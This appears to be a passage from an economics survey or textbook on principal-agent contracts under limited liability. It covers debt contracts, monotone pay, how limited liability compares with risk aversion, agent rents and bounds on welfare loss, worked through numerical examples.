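A contract that pays only for the highest outcome gives the agent no reason to care which of the others occurs. Carroll warns that this can go badly wrong if the principal has misjudged what the agent can do. If the designer could spend 1.9 on a flashy site that earns 7 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise, he would prefer it under (0, 0, 3) to the careful job, which costs him 2. The owner would lose only 1/6 on average, because the middle outcome is worth only 1, but the loss may be severe where lower outcomes are valuable.

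### When better results earn less

Without decreasing returns, the cheapest contract may pay less for a better outcome than for a worse one. Dütting and colleagues (2018) give an example with four actions and six outcomes, where the outcomes can represent a salesperson's possible sales. The last row shows the best payments.

| Action | Cost | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
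| 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 4.99 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5.09 |
| Payment | | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 | |

The company wants action 3, which costs it 2.04 on average and leaves it 2.95. Action 4 would raise sales by 0.1 but cost the salesperson another 0.2. This last step costs him much less than the earlier ones, so he is easily tempted to take it. Paying for sales of 5.2 or 5.1 would add to the temptation, because 5.2 occurs only under action 4 and 5.1 is more likely under action 4 than under action 3. Sales of 5 are equally likely under actions 3 and 4 but less likely under action 2, so the company can pay for them to discourage lower effort without encouraging action 4. Under these payments, the salesperson is indifferent between all four actions.

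Dütting and colleagues object that such a contract invites the salesperson to hide or cancel orders. In this example, if he can cancel orders, he will report sales of 5 whenever he reaches 5 or more. Action 4 guarantees sales of at least 5, so he takes it and collects 3.93 every time. The company is left with 5 − 3.93 = 1.07 instead of 2.95.

Stole's remedy is to require that pay never fall as the outcome improves, but this makes some actions impossible to induce. Dütting and colleagues show that an action is implementable with such pay unless some mixture of other actions costs less and is at least as likely to reach or exceed every level of output. Such pay cannot induce action 2 in the three-action example, where the principal had to pay less for the best outcome than for the middle one. Action 2 costs 1 and leads to the worst, middle and best outcomes with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.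 Taking action 1 with probability 0.4 and action 3 with probability 0.6 costs only 0.9 and gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

Requiring non-decreasing pay reduces the company's profit only slightly, but it leads to a strange contract. The company now does best by asking for action 4, for instance by paying 8.8 for sales of 5.2 and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is 2.2, which just covers the salesperson's cost, and the company keeps 2.89. In other cases, the loss is far larger. With n actions, the best contract overall may earn the principal up to n − 1 times as much as the best contract with non-decreasing pay.

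### Innes and the debt contract

Paying 8.8 for sales worth 5.2 creates new opportunities to cheat. A salesperson who did no work and sold 1 could secretly buy another 4.2 and collect 8.8. The company would prefer sales of 5.1 to 5.2, so it might lose an order on purpose.

Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, ruled out this kind of contract by adding a monotonicity requirement. In his model, an entrepreneur with no wealth of his own (the agent) needs money for his firm from an investor (the principal). *Moral Hazard and Capital Structure Dynamics* (Dewatripont, Legros and Matthews, 2003) describes the requirement as a rule that the investor's income must not fall as the firm earns more. Otherwise the investor might sabotage the firm, or the entrepreneur might borrow secretly to inflate its results. If the entrepreneur's income must not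 fall either, each extra dollar the firm earns raises his pay by between zero and one dollar.

Innes showed that the best contract is then debt. The entrepreneur owes a fixed amount D, and if the firm earns less than that, the investor takes everything. In the notation used so far,

t_j = max(r_j − D, 0)

The contract (0, 0, 3) already has this form, with D = 4. The website's owner gets everything the site earns up to 4, and the designer keeps the rest.

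The proof compares debt with any other contract that meets the requirements. It assumes risk neutrality and the monotone likelihood ratio property.

1. Let i be the action the agent takes under the other contract. Choose D so that debt gives him the same expected pay if he takes action i again.
2. Debt pays him nothing for outcomes below D, so it cannot pay more there than the other contract. Above D, it gives him every extra unit, so the difference can only move in favour of debt as the outcome improves. Debt therefore pays less for poor outcomes and more for good ones.
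3. Less costly actions make poor outcomes relatively more likely, so they earn the agent no more under debt than they did before. He therefore has no new reason to work less than action i requires, though he may want to work more.
4. If he takes action i, both parties are as well off as before. If he takes a costlier action, he does so because he likes it at least as much, and the investor also gains or breaks even, because better outcomes never reduce the investor's share.

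Applying Innes's requirement to the salesperson gives the last row of this table:

| Requirement | Payments for the six outcomes | Action | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04, 0) | 3 | 2.95 |
| Pay never falls | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8.8) | 4 | 2.89 |
| Neither side's share falls | (0, 0, 2.55, 2.65, 2.75, 2.85) | 3 | 2.35 |

The last contract is a debt contract with D = 2.35. Under action 3, sales are always at least 4.9, so the salesperson can always pay the company in full. The company keeps 0.6 less than under the first contract, but neither side can gain by manipulating the results.

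Debt is risky for the agent, who gets nothing when results are poor, so it is not the best contract in Innes's model if the agent is risk-averse. Dewatripont and colleagues find that, in their model, debt can again be the best initial contract if the investor sees the agent's effort, the two can renegotiate before the results are known, and the agent has the bargaining power when they do. The debt gives the agent a strong reason to work, and once the agent has worked, the two can replace it with a contract that shares the risk better.

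### Conditions for debt and for capped bonuses

The monotone likelihood ratio property is stronger than the result requires. *The Form of Incentive Contracts* (Poblete and Spulber, 2011) replaces it with a weaker condition, while still requiring that pay rise by between zero and one unit for each extra unit of output.

If pay can never fall, a contract is in effect a series of small bonuses, each of which the agent earns by clearing some threshold of output. The principal should therefore care how effort changes the probability of clearing a threshold, not the probability of hitting one particular outcome. In Poblete and Spulber's model, output Π depends on effort a and on a random state θ, such as the weather, with density f and cumulative distribution F. Let Π_a and Π_θ be the rates at which output rises with effort and with the state. The critical ratio is

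ρ = f(θ)/(1 − F(θ)) × Π_a/Π_θ

The ratio compares the incentive gain with the cost to the principal when she makes the contract slightly steeper around the output in state θ. The gain is proportional to f(θ)Π_a. The cost is proportional to (1 − F(θ))Π_θ, because she has to pay the extra amount in every better state too. The ratio also equals the percentage increase in the probability of exceeding that output when effort rises by one unit.

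The principal's problem is linear in the slope of the contract, so she sets the slope at one where the ratio is above a cutoff and at zero where it is below. The form of the contract follows from how the ratio changes as the state improves:

| Critical ratio | Agent's pay | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | max(Π − r, 0) | Debt |
| Falls | min(Π, r) | Capped bonus |
| Constant | A fixed share of Π, among others | Linear contract |

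Suppose that output is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum, and that more effort raises the maximum from 100 to 110. The chance that output exceeds 20 rises from 80 to about 82 percent, a relative increase of about one-fortieth. The chance that it exceeds 80 rises from 20 to about 27 percent, a relative increase of more than a third. Paying the agent for exceeding a high threshold therefore gives much more incentive per dollar of expected pay, so debt is the best contract.

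The opposite happens when effort matters most in bad conditions. Maintenance, for example, may keep a machine running through a harsh winter but make little difference in a mild one. The principal then does best by letting the agent keep all output up to a cap. Poblete and Spulber suggest that this may explain why firms often cap bonuses, but they expect a rising critical ratio, and hence debt, to be more common. The ratio is constant only in special cases, such as when output is the sum of effort and an exponentially distributed shock. Even then, a linear contract is only as good as any other that leads to the same effort.

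The monotone likelihood ratio property implies a rising critical ratio, but the converse is false. In Stole's example with two levels of effort, high effort makes the low, middle and high outcomes 0.8, 0.25 and 5 times as likely as low effort does, so the property fails at the middle outcome. But high effort makes the agent 1.2 times as likely to reach at least the middle outcome and 5 times as likely to reach the high one. These ratios rise with the threshold, which is enough for the argument for debt.

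If debt is so often the best contract, why do firms also sell shares? *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems* (2024) answers this by adding a capacity constraint, which limits how much effort the agent can exert. Poblete and Spulber point to an older answer by Jensen and Meckling, who argued in 1976 that debt gives managers a stronger reason to work but distorts their choice of projects and brings monitoring and bankruptcy costs. In the models of Innes and of Poblete and Spulber, the agent chooses only how hard to work, so these disadvantages of debt do not arise.

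## Whether limited liability is a form of risk aversion

Several of the computer science papers above trace their model to Grossman and Hart, although their agent is risk-neutral and Grossman and Hart's is risk-averse. Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen defend this in a footnote to *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort*, describing their model as the classic one coupled with "the particular form of agent risk-aversion captured by limited liability". In their 2018 paper, Dütting and colleagues make the weaker claim that limited liability "plays the same role" as risk aversion in ruling out trivial solutions, by which they mean selling the project to the agent.

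The weaker claim is right, but risk aversion and limited liability keep the owner from selling the website project to the designer for different reasons. A risk-averse designer can still buy the project, but he will pay less for it. With the exponential utility function used earlier, he would pay at most 3.48 instead of 4, and the owner turns this down because the best contract brings her 3.68. Under limited liability, where no payment to him may be negative, the designer cannot buy the project at any positive price, because he would have to pay even when the site earned nothing.

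### A utility function with a cliff

Proving the stronger claim requires a risk-averse utility function that reproduces limited liability. The natural candidate gives the agent utility t from a payment t ≥ 0 and utility minus infinity from any negative payment.

This function is concave, which is the usual definition of risk aversion if risk neutrality is included. Concavity requires that the utility of an average payment be at least the average of the utilities. For two non-negative payments, these are equal. If either payment is negative, the average of the utilities is minus infinity, so the condition holds.

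Suppose also that every outcome is possible under every action, as Grossman and Hart assume. Any contract with a negative payment then gives the agent an expected utility of minus infinity, so he refuses it. Among the remaining contracts, he behaves like a risk-neutral agent. The principal therefore faces the same problem as under limited liability and gets the same profit.

Without that assumption, the two problems can differ. Suppose that working costs the agent 1 and always succeeds, while shirking costs nothing and succeeds half the time. With a floor of zero, the principal has to pay 2 for success, because the agent works only if the payment b satisfies b − 1 ≥ b/2. But if the agent has the utility function with the cliff, she can pay 1 for success and threaten a small fine for failure. He accepts the contract and works, since working always succeeds and shirking risks the fine. The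 threat halves her wage bill at no cost to her, but an actual limited liability constraint would forbid the fine.

### Which of Grossman and Hart's assumptions fails

The utility function that jumps down to minus infinity when the payment is negative satisfies most of Grossman and Hart's assumptions. It is concave, it is increasing over non-negative payments, and the agent's ranking of money gambles does not depend on his action. But it violates the assumption that utility falls without bound as the payment approaches its lower limit, because utility approaches zero as the payment falls to zero.

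Grossman and Hart prove that the individual rationality (participation) constraint binds, but their proof fails if the agent already receives the minimum payment after some outcome, because the principal cannot lower the agent's utility after that outcome. Kadan and Swinkels give the same reason why the constraint need not bind in their model.

One might hope that the cliff is at least a limiting case of the agents that Grossman and Hart study. Consider the utility function

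u(t) = t + ε ln t

where ε is a small positive number. It meets all their requirements for payments above zero. As ε shrinks, it comes as close as one likes to t at every positive payment. If ε is 0.01, the cheapest contract for a careful job pays the designer practically nothing when the site earns 1, and about 2.49 when it earns 7. All payments are positive, yet the designer's expected utility is exactly zero and the owner keeps 3.92.

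The owner's profit stays at about 3.92 as ε approaches zero, but it is 3.5 with limited liability and a risk-neutral designer. As with Mirrlees's rare punishment, logarithmic utility lets the owner punish the designer severely without taking any money from him. The worst she can do to a risk-neutral designer is pay him zero. The limited-liability model is therefore not the limit of Grossman and Hart's model as ε approaches zero, even though its utility function is the limit of theirs.

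### Attitudes to risk above the floor

The agent under limited liability is risk-neutral as long as every payment is at least zero. The contract (0, 0, 3) pays a careful designer 2.5 on average, and he values it at 2.5, so he would gain nothing from insurance that replaced it with a fixed 2.5.

The owner could replace the payment of 3 with a coin toss for 6 or nothing. This would not affect a risk-neutral designer's choices or her expected profit. The designer with exponential utility would value the coin toss at 2.26 units of utility and the certain payment at 2.59, so he would need more money to compensate him for the risk. Holmstrom's reason for keeping pure noise out of a contract is that it exposes the agent to pointless risk, which does not apply to a risk-neutral agent with limited liability.

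Economists call one person more risk-averse than another if he turns down every gamble that the other turns down. By this standard, the agent with the cliff is more risk-averse than a risk-neutral one. But he cannot be ranked against the exponential designer. The exponential designer prefers a certain 3 to the coin toss for 6, while the agent with the cliff is indifferent. The exponential designer accepts an even chance of winning 2 or losing 1, which the agent with the cliff refuses.

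The difference between limited liability and risk aversion is clearer when the designer has savings. Suppose he has 0.5 in the bank, which the owner can take if the site does badly. The contract (−0.5, −0.5, 2.5) then gets a risk-neutral designer to do a careful job for an expected payment of 2, which restores the owner's full profit of 4. For the exponential designer, who faces no floor on his pay, the same savings reduce the owner's profit from 3.68 to 3.54. The designer is as averse to risk as before, and because he is richer, he needs more pay to make the same effort worthwhile.

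### Rent or risk premium

In the running example, the owner's expected payment for a careful job can exceed the effort cost of 2 for three reasons. The first is the limited-liability rent, which makes the designer better off than if he refused. The second is the risk premium. The third is that extra money is worth less and less to the exponential designer, so he needs a guaranteed payment of 2.23 to make up for two units of effort. He would need this much even if the owner could watch him work, so the third reason has nothing to do with hidden action.

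| Designer | Payments | Rent | Risk premium | Extra pay for effort | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, no floor | (−4, −3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Risk-averse, no floor | (0, −0.49, 2.88) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 3.68 |
| Risk-neutral, floor of zero | (0, 0, 3) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 3.50 |
| Risk-averse, floor of zero | (0, 0, 3.57) | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 3.03 |

(Amounts may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

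With a payment floor but no risk aversion, the owner loses 0.5 and the designer gains it, so together they still get 4. With risk aversion but no floor, the owner loses 0.32 and the designer gains nothing, since the contract leaves him as well off as if he had refused it. Only 0.08 of the owner's loss arises because she can't see his effort.

When risk aversion and limited liability both apply, the payment for the best outcome must give the designer three more units of utility than a payment of zero, which requires paying him 3.57. He is then as well off as with a fixed wage of 2.88, although he would have accepted 2.23, so his rent is 0.65. The owner loses 0.97, more than the 0.82 she would lose from the two problems separately. The floor on payments prevents her from creating part of the gap in utility by charging him for the middle outcome, so she has to create the whole gap through higher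 pay, where each unit of utility costs her more.

Di Tillio, in the textbook section *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, draws the same contrast with a manager who must earn at least 100 euros even if the project fails. The floor lowers the firm's profit from 1,875 to 1,800 euros and raises the manager's expected wage by the same amount, from 625 to 700. This is inefficient only if the firm has an alternative worth between 1,800 and 1,875, because it then drops a project it should have undertaken. If the manager is instead risk-averse, the firm's extra spending does not make him better off, even when the project goes ahead.

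Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen cite Carroll's 2015 paper as a precedent for linking limited liability to risk aversion. But Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, distinguish the two, noting that risk aversion in an earlier model "leads to a different tradeoff" from the one that limited liability creates in theirs. When the agent is risk-averse, the principal weighs incentives against insurance, whereas under limited liability she weighs incentives against the rent she has to leave him.

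Under Grossman and Hart's most general utility function, the agent can earn a rent even without a floor on payments, so a rent does not prove that there is a floor. Krulce (1992), in *Efficiency wages and executive compensation*, finds that such rents are rare. The participation constraint always binds, leaving the agent no rent, if the agent's aversion to risk, measured in terms of his action, does not increase. In simulations without this condition, the constraint still bound more than 96 percent of the time for every combination of parameters.

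Krulce takes this as evidence against the idea that firms pay above the market wage to make workers afraid of losing their jobs. It also suggests that firms could usually get the same work from highly paid executives for less. A floor on payments undermines both conclusions because it makes rents common. So an economist who treats limited liability as a form of risk aversion could misjudge whether high pay is a mistake or the cheapest way to motivate someone.

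### When losses fall on someone else

Limited liability can also make people seek risk. Gollier, Koehl and Rochet, in *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, study a risk-averse firm that chooses how much to invest in a risky project. If the project loses more than the firm owns, others bear the rest. They prove that the firm always takes more risk than it would with full liability. If the firm is worth less than a certain amount, it "bets for resurrection" by investing as much as it can.

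The reason is that the firm's utility is flat below zero. Suppose someone with the exponential designer's utility function has assets of 1 and can take an even chance of winning or losing 4. If he had to pay all his losses, he would decline, because the gamble would give him an expected utility of 0.22, compared with 0.95 from keeping what he has. If he can lose only the 1 he owns, the gamble's expected utility is 1.97 and he accepts. He would accept even if his chance of winning were only one in three, when the gamble loses 1.33 on average, including the losses he wouldn't have to pay.

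Such a person may also have little use for insurance. Sinn (1982), in *Kinked Utility and the Demand for Human Wealth and Liability Insurance*, assumes that utility is flat below the minimum level of wealth that society guarantees. Even risk-averse people may then find insurance not worth its price. For example, someone who owns 10 and has a one-in-ten chance of causing damage of 50 can lose only the 10, so his expected loss is 1, while a fair premium would be 5.

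This can describe the same limit on payments as the utility function with the cliff, although it seems to be the opposite. Suppose the penniless designer signs the sale contract (−4, −3, 3) and the owner later finds that she cannot collect, so the actual payments are (0, 0, 3). The designer's utility from a promised payment t is then max(t, 0), which is convex, like that of a risk lover. If he instead refuses to sign any contract with a negative payment, his utility function has the cliff and is concave. In both cases, his utility is linear in the money he actually receives, and the owner can get at most 3.5.

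The curvature therefore comes from the way the modeller writes down the floor. It reveals nothing about what the designer thinks of risk.

The two versions of limited liability differ when no contract governs the gamble. A floor on payments restricts the contracts the principal can offer, but she can account for it when designing one. When a firm gambles with its creditors' money, nobody has designed a contract to control the losses.

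### Contracts that anticipate the gamble

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed executives' reckless decisions on bonuses combined with limited liability. In *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?*, Malcomson (2010) calls this argument incomplete because a firm's owner knows about the limit and can design the contract to counteract it.

If the manager already has all the information he needs, a fixed wage plus a very small share of the return is enough, because he then ranks decisions exactly as a risk-neutral owner would. But if he must first work to gather information, a share large enough to make him do so may be very expensive, because his pay can never fall below the minimum. It is cheaper for the owner to raise the reward for outcomes that are more likely if he has done the work. Those may be the riskier outcomes or the safer ones.

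In Malcomson's example, a manager bids to supply a good without knowing how much the buyer will pay. A higher bid earns more if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. If research reveals an upper limit on what the buyer will pay, an informed manager tends to bid less than an uninformed one, so a low bid is evidence of research. Rewarding low bids leads him to bid more cautiously than the owner would with the same information, so a risk-neutral manager looks risk-averse only because of his contract. If research instead reveals a lower limit, high bids are the evidence, and rewarding them leads him to take too much risk.

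Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, reach a similar conclusion for a risk-neutral fund manager who chooses both how hard to work and how risky a portfolio to hold. One optimal contract in their model pays a fixed bonus if the return exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold leads the manager to take more risk.

The investor has a reason to raise the threshold, because this hurts a lazy manager proportionately more than a diligent one. She also has a reason to lower it, because a lazy manager who takes less risk is easier to detect. When the effect of effort and its cost are both small, which reason is stronger depends on how much expected return the manager sacrifices by departing from the efficient level of risk. If he sacrifices a lot, the threshold is high and he takes too much risk, whereas if he sacrifices little, he is too cautious. This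 result is less secure than Malcomson's. Malcomson points out that it depends on the first-order approach, which Palomino and Prat cannot guarantee is valid.

### Agents who are both protected and risk-averse

If limited liability were a form of risk aversion, adding it to a model with a risk-averse agent would only make him more so. But the two have quite different effects on the shape of pay. Suppose the principal wants high effort in this example:

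| Effort | Cost | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Low | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The cheapest payments, for an agent with an outside option of zero, are:

| Agent | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, no floor | −2.19 | 2.60 | 3.13 | 1.85 |
| Risk-neutral, floor of zero | 0 | 0 | 7.50 | 3.00 |
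| Risk-averse, floor of zero | 0 | 2.88 | 9.81 | 5.07 |

Without a floor on pay, the risk-averse agent gets nearly the same pay for the two better outcomes and a fine for the worst one, which is the strongest evidence of low effort. The floor rules out the fine, so the principal must motivate the agent with rewards. If he is risk-neutral, she puts all of his pay on the best outcome. If he is risk-averse, she moves some of it to the middle outcome, because a single large prize would give him too little utility for what it costs her.

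Kadan and Swinkels show that this combination leads to pay that resembles a stock option. The agent gets the minimum for all outcomes below some threshold, and above it his pay rises according to the same first-order formula as in Holmstrom's model. They compare this to a book contract, where the author keeps the advance whatever happens and earns royalties only if sales are high enough. The standard model with a risk-averse agent does not explain the flat pay below the threshold, because pay in its optimal contracts rises everywhere.

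If the agent earns a rent, the flat part of his pay schedule is long, and he should get no bonus for any output below the level at which effort most reduces the chance of falling short. Kadan and Swinkels expect this level to be not much below the current stock price for a healthy company that adds incentives to its managers' existing pay. Such a company should therefore offer options instead of shares, because shares would also reward the managers at much lower prices.

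The minimum payment can matter even if the agent never receives it. Kadan and Swinkels describe a salesperson who, without limited liability, would pay the firm $10,000 in bad periods. If the law forbids this, the best contract may never pay him less than $20,000, because the firm now asks for a different level of effort.

The same thing happens in the running example if the designer is slightly more risk-averse. With eights instead of tens in his utility function, the owner would keep 3.58 from a careful job if there were no floor. The floor reduces this to 2.87, so she asks for a routine job instead, pays a flat 1.07 for either result and keeps 2.93. The floor has cost her 0.65, but the designer gets no rent and his pay shows no sign of the floor. According to the abstract of the 2008 version of Kadan and Swinkels's paper, written with Ian Jewitt, such cases are excluded when effort is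 continuous and the cost of inducing it would be convex without the floor.

The combination also makes the problem harder to solve. Ke and Ryan (2017), in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems*, study a strictly risk-averse agent with a minimum wage. Because the participation constraint may not bind, their method must also find how much utility above his outside option the best contract gives the agent.

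The usual theory predicts weaker incentives in riskier jobs, because a risk-averse agent needs more compensation for uncertain pay, but several empirical studies have found otherwise. Budde and Kräkel's *Limited Liability and the Risk-Incentive Relationship* shows that a standard model combining risk aversion with limited liability can account for a positive relationship between risk and incentives. Kräkel's *Limited Liability and the Trade-off between Risk and Incentives* (2007) takes the same approach.

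### What the claim is good for

The footnote is therefore correct as a statement about notation. If every outcome is possible under every action, a concave utility function can stand in for the floor. But it would be a mistake to apply Grossman and Hart's results on insurance and binding participation constraints to the model with a floor.

Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen treat limited liability as a constraint in its own right, rather than mistaking it for risk aversion, when they look for the contract that earns the principal the most. It makes no difference to their main theorem, which concerns the actions a principal can induce from agents with different private costs.

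## What limited liability costs the two parties

A floor on payments can cost the principal money in two ways. If she still recommends the action with the highest welfare, she may have to leave the agent a rent, which is a transfer from her to him and doesn't change their total welfare. If she recommends a different action to avoid the rent, their total welfare falls.

### The rent

In the running example, limited liability only transfers surplus from the owner to the designer. Under the payment vector (0, 0, 3), the designer still does the careful job, which is efficient, and the 0.5 that the owner loses goes to the designer as rent.

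Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2016), in *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability*, compare the principal to a monopsonist, the only buyer in a market. In the example, the owner is buying probability of the best outcome, a site that earns 7. A routine job provides a probability of 1/2 and costs the designer 1, or 2 per unit of probability. A careful job adds another 1/3 at an extra cost of 1, or 3 per unit. The owner cannot pay different prices for the two parts, because she cannot tell which job produced a site that earns 7. To get the additional 1/3, she has to pay 3 per unit for the first 1/2 as well, which is 1 per unit more than it cost the designer. The designer's rent is therefore 1/2 × 1 = 0.5.

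The rent depends on how well the outcomes distinguish the actions. In the example, the chance of earning 7 after a routine job is 0.6 times the chance after a careful one. If this ratio were 0.5 or less, there would be no rent. If it were 0.8, the lowest expected payment for a careful job would be 5 and the rent would be 3.

### How much the designer would need to own

If the designer has savings of ℓ, the lowest allowed payment falls to −ℓ, and the owner can offer (−ℓ, −ℓ, 3 − ℓ). This raises the owner's profit to 3.5 + ℓ and lowers the designer's rent to 0.5 − ℓ.

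At ℓ = 0.5 the rent is gone and the owner earns the first-best profit of 4. Her profit would not rise if the designer had more savings, because he would refuse a contract worth less than zero to him. When the payment floor is negative, he may lose ℓ by idling under the contract, so individual rationality no longer holds automatically and she has to impose it separately. If she left it out, she would calculate a profit of 4.5 at ℓ = 1, which is more than the project is worth.

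The same argument works for any action the principal can implement. If C_i is the lowest expected payment that implements action i when payments cannot fall below zero, then the lowest when they can fall to −ℓ is the larger of C_i − ℓ and c_i. The savings that restore the first best therefore equal the rent that the efficient action would earn the agent if he had no savings. In the example they are 0.5, much less than the 3 he would need in reserve to buy the project.

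### When the owner settles for a routine job

If the highest reward drops from 7 to 5, the expected reward falls to 3 for a routine job and 4.33 for a careful one. The routine job still costs the owner 1 and the careful one 2.5. The careful job still has the higher welfare, at 2.33 against 2, but the owner now earns 1.83 from it and 2 from the routine job. She therefore recommends the routine job, which reduces welfare by 0.33.

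The designer gains nothing from limited liability in this case because the routine job gives him no rent. The careful job would have given him a rent of 0.5. The owner keeps 2, less than the 2.33 she would have kept without the floor.

For a general highest reward r, the welfare of the two jobs is

- routine: (1 + r)/2 − 1 = (r − 1)/2
- careful: (1 + 5r)/6 − 2 = (5r − 11)/6

The careful job yields higher welfare when r is above 4. The owner's profit equals welfare under the routine job but is 0.5 below welfare under the careful job. She therefore prefers the careful job only when it raises welfare by at least 0.5, which requires r to be at least 5.5.

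| Highest reward | Welfare, routine | Welfare, careful | Owner's profit, routine | Owner's profit, careful | She recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.17 | Routine |
| 5 | 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 1.83 | Routine |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | Careful |

When r is between 4 and 5.5, limited liability changes the recommended action. The loss grows with r over this range and approaches 0.5, the rent the principal avoids paying.

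Even small savings would let the designer make the careful job worthwhile for the owner. When the highest reward is 5, the owner needs only another 1/6 to prefer that job. The designer would gladly give up this amount from his rent of 0.5, but he has to be able to pay it when the site does badly.

| Designer's savings | Job | Owner's profit | Designer's gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Routine | 2 | 0 | 2 |
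| 0.2 | Careful | 2.03 | 0.30 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | Careful | 2.33 | 0 | 2.33 |

A designer with modest savings does better than one with none or one with plenty. An outside option would have a similar effect. If he could earn 0.2 elsewhere, the owner would have to pay him 1.2 for a routine job, leaving her 1.8. She would then prefer the payment vector (0, 0, 3), which he would accept unchanged and which leaves her 1.83.

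The welfare loss arises because the principal chooses the contract and wants to profit from it. If she cared only about welfare, she could give a single agent the whole reward, as *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) points out.

### Whether the recommended action is always too low

In the example, the owner asks for too little effort, never too much. Carroll proves that if individual rationality is redundant, no optimal contract induces an action costlier than the most efficient one. This result holds under the same conditions that make it optimal to pay only for the highest outcome, including decreasing returns to effort.

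The agent's rent never falls as the action becomes costlier. Let b_i be the smallest payment for the highest outcome that induces action i. With decreasing returns, b_i does not fall as i rises. Under b_(i+1), the agent could still take action i and gain at least as much as he did under b_i. Since b_(i+1) induces action i + 1, that action must be at least as good for him. If the principal induced an action costlier than the efficient one, welfare would fall but the agent's rent would not, so her profit would be lower.

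Without these conditions, the error can go the other way. Suppose the highest reward is again 7, but the designer could also build a deluxe site, at a cost of 3, that always earns 6.8. Its welfare is 3.8, less than the 4 of a careful job. No other job earns 6.8, so that result shows that the designer built the deluxe site, and the owner can pay 3 for it and nothing for any other result. She keeps 3.8, compared with 3.5 from the careful job, so she recommends the deluxe site even though it costs more and is less efficient. The company that could not let pay fall as sales rose similarly asked for an action with welfare of 2.89 when another would have produced 2.99.

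Proof of this kind can also remove the cost of limited liability. In one of Carroll's exercises, the reader shows that the principal gets the full first-best profit if some outcome is possible only under the efficient action. Suppose a careful job wins a design prize one time in ten and no other job ever does. The owner can pay the designer 20 if the job wins and nothing otherwise. The designer then gets 2 on average, which just covers his cost, and the owner keeps 4 on average. The owner must be able to pay 20 even though the site earns at most 7.

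### How large the welfare loss can be

Balmaceda and colleagues ask how bad the loss can get. They measure it as W*/W, the highest welfare of any action divided by the welfare of the action that the principal recommends. (If several actions are equally profitable to her, they take the one with the lowest welfare.) Both parties are risk-neutral, the floor is zero, and every outcome is possible under every action. Let p_i again be the probability of the highest outcome under action i, with actions in order of cost. With more than two outcomes, they make three further assumptions:

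- the monotone likelihood ratio property holds
- the ratio (c_i − c_(i−1))/(p_i − p_(i−1)) never falls as actions become costlier, which is a weaker form of decreasing returns
- welfare has a single peak, so it does not fall before the efficient action or rise after it

They then prove that

W*/W ≤ 1 + Σ_i (p_i − p_(i−1))/p_i ≤ 1 + ln(p_n/p_1)

where the sum runs from the second action to the last. Each of its n − 1 terms is less than one, so the ratio is never more than n, the number of actions. The logarithm gives a limit that does not depend on n. If the costliest action makes the highest outcome ten times as likely as the cheapest one does, the best welfare is at most 3.3 times what the parties get, however many actions lie between.

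The weaker bound of n has a short proof. Let W_i be the welfare of action i, and take any action i above the recommended one but no higher than the efficient one.

1. The cheapest contract for action i makes the agent indifferent between i and i − 1. His rent is therefore p_(i−1)b_i − c_(i−1), where b_i is the payment for the highest outcome.
2. Welfare does not fall between i − 1 and i, so the extra cost is at most the extra reward. This means that b_i is at most (R_i − R_(i−1))/(p_i − p_(i−1)).
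3. By the monotone likelihood ratio property, the expected reward rises by a smaller proportion than the probability of the highest outcome. The bound in step 2 is therefore at most R_(i−1)/p_(i−1), and the rent is at most R_(i−1) − c_(i−1), which is W_(i−1).
4. The principal's profit from action i is its welfare minus the rent, so it is at least W_i − W_(i−1).
5. She recommends another action, so her profit from that one is at least as large, and its welfare W is larger still or equal. Each step up to the efficient action therefore adds at most W. There are at most n − 1 steps, so W* is at most nW.

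In the running example, the owner never recommends idling when the highest reward is between 4 and 5.5, so only the step from a routine to a careful job matters. The bound for that step is 1 + (1/3)/(5/6) = 1.4. The actual ratio is 1.17 at a reward of 5 and approaches 1.22 as the reward nears 5.5. It would approach 1.4 if the middle outcome were worth nothing and the highest were worth just under 4.5.

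Can the loss really be as large as n? Here is a case with four actions in which a project either succeeds and earns 1,000 or fails and earns nothing:

| Action | Chance of success | Cost | Welfare | Pay for success | Principal's profit | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 900 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 990 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 999 | 1 | 2.7 |

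Each step up raises welfare by 0.9, and the agent gets all of it. The principal earns 1 whatever she recommends. If each step cost the agent slightly more, she would strictly prefer action 1, and total welfare would be 1 instead of almost 3.7. If the chance of success rose by a factor of 100 at each step instead of 10, the ratio could come close to 3.97. Balmaceda and colleagues also use geometrically growing success probabilities in their worst case, and get a ratio as close to n as they like.

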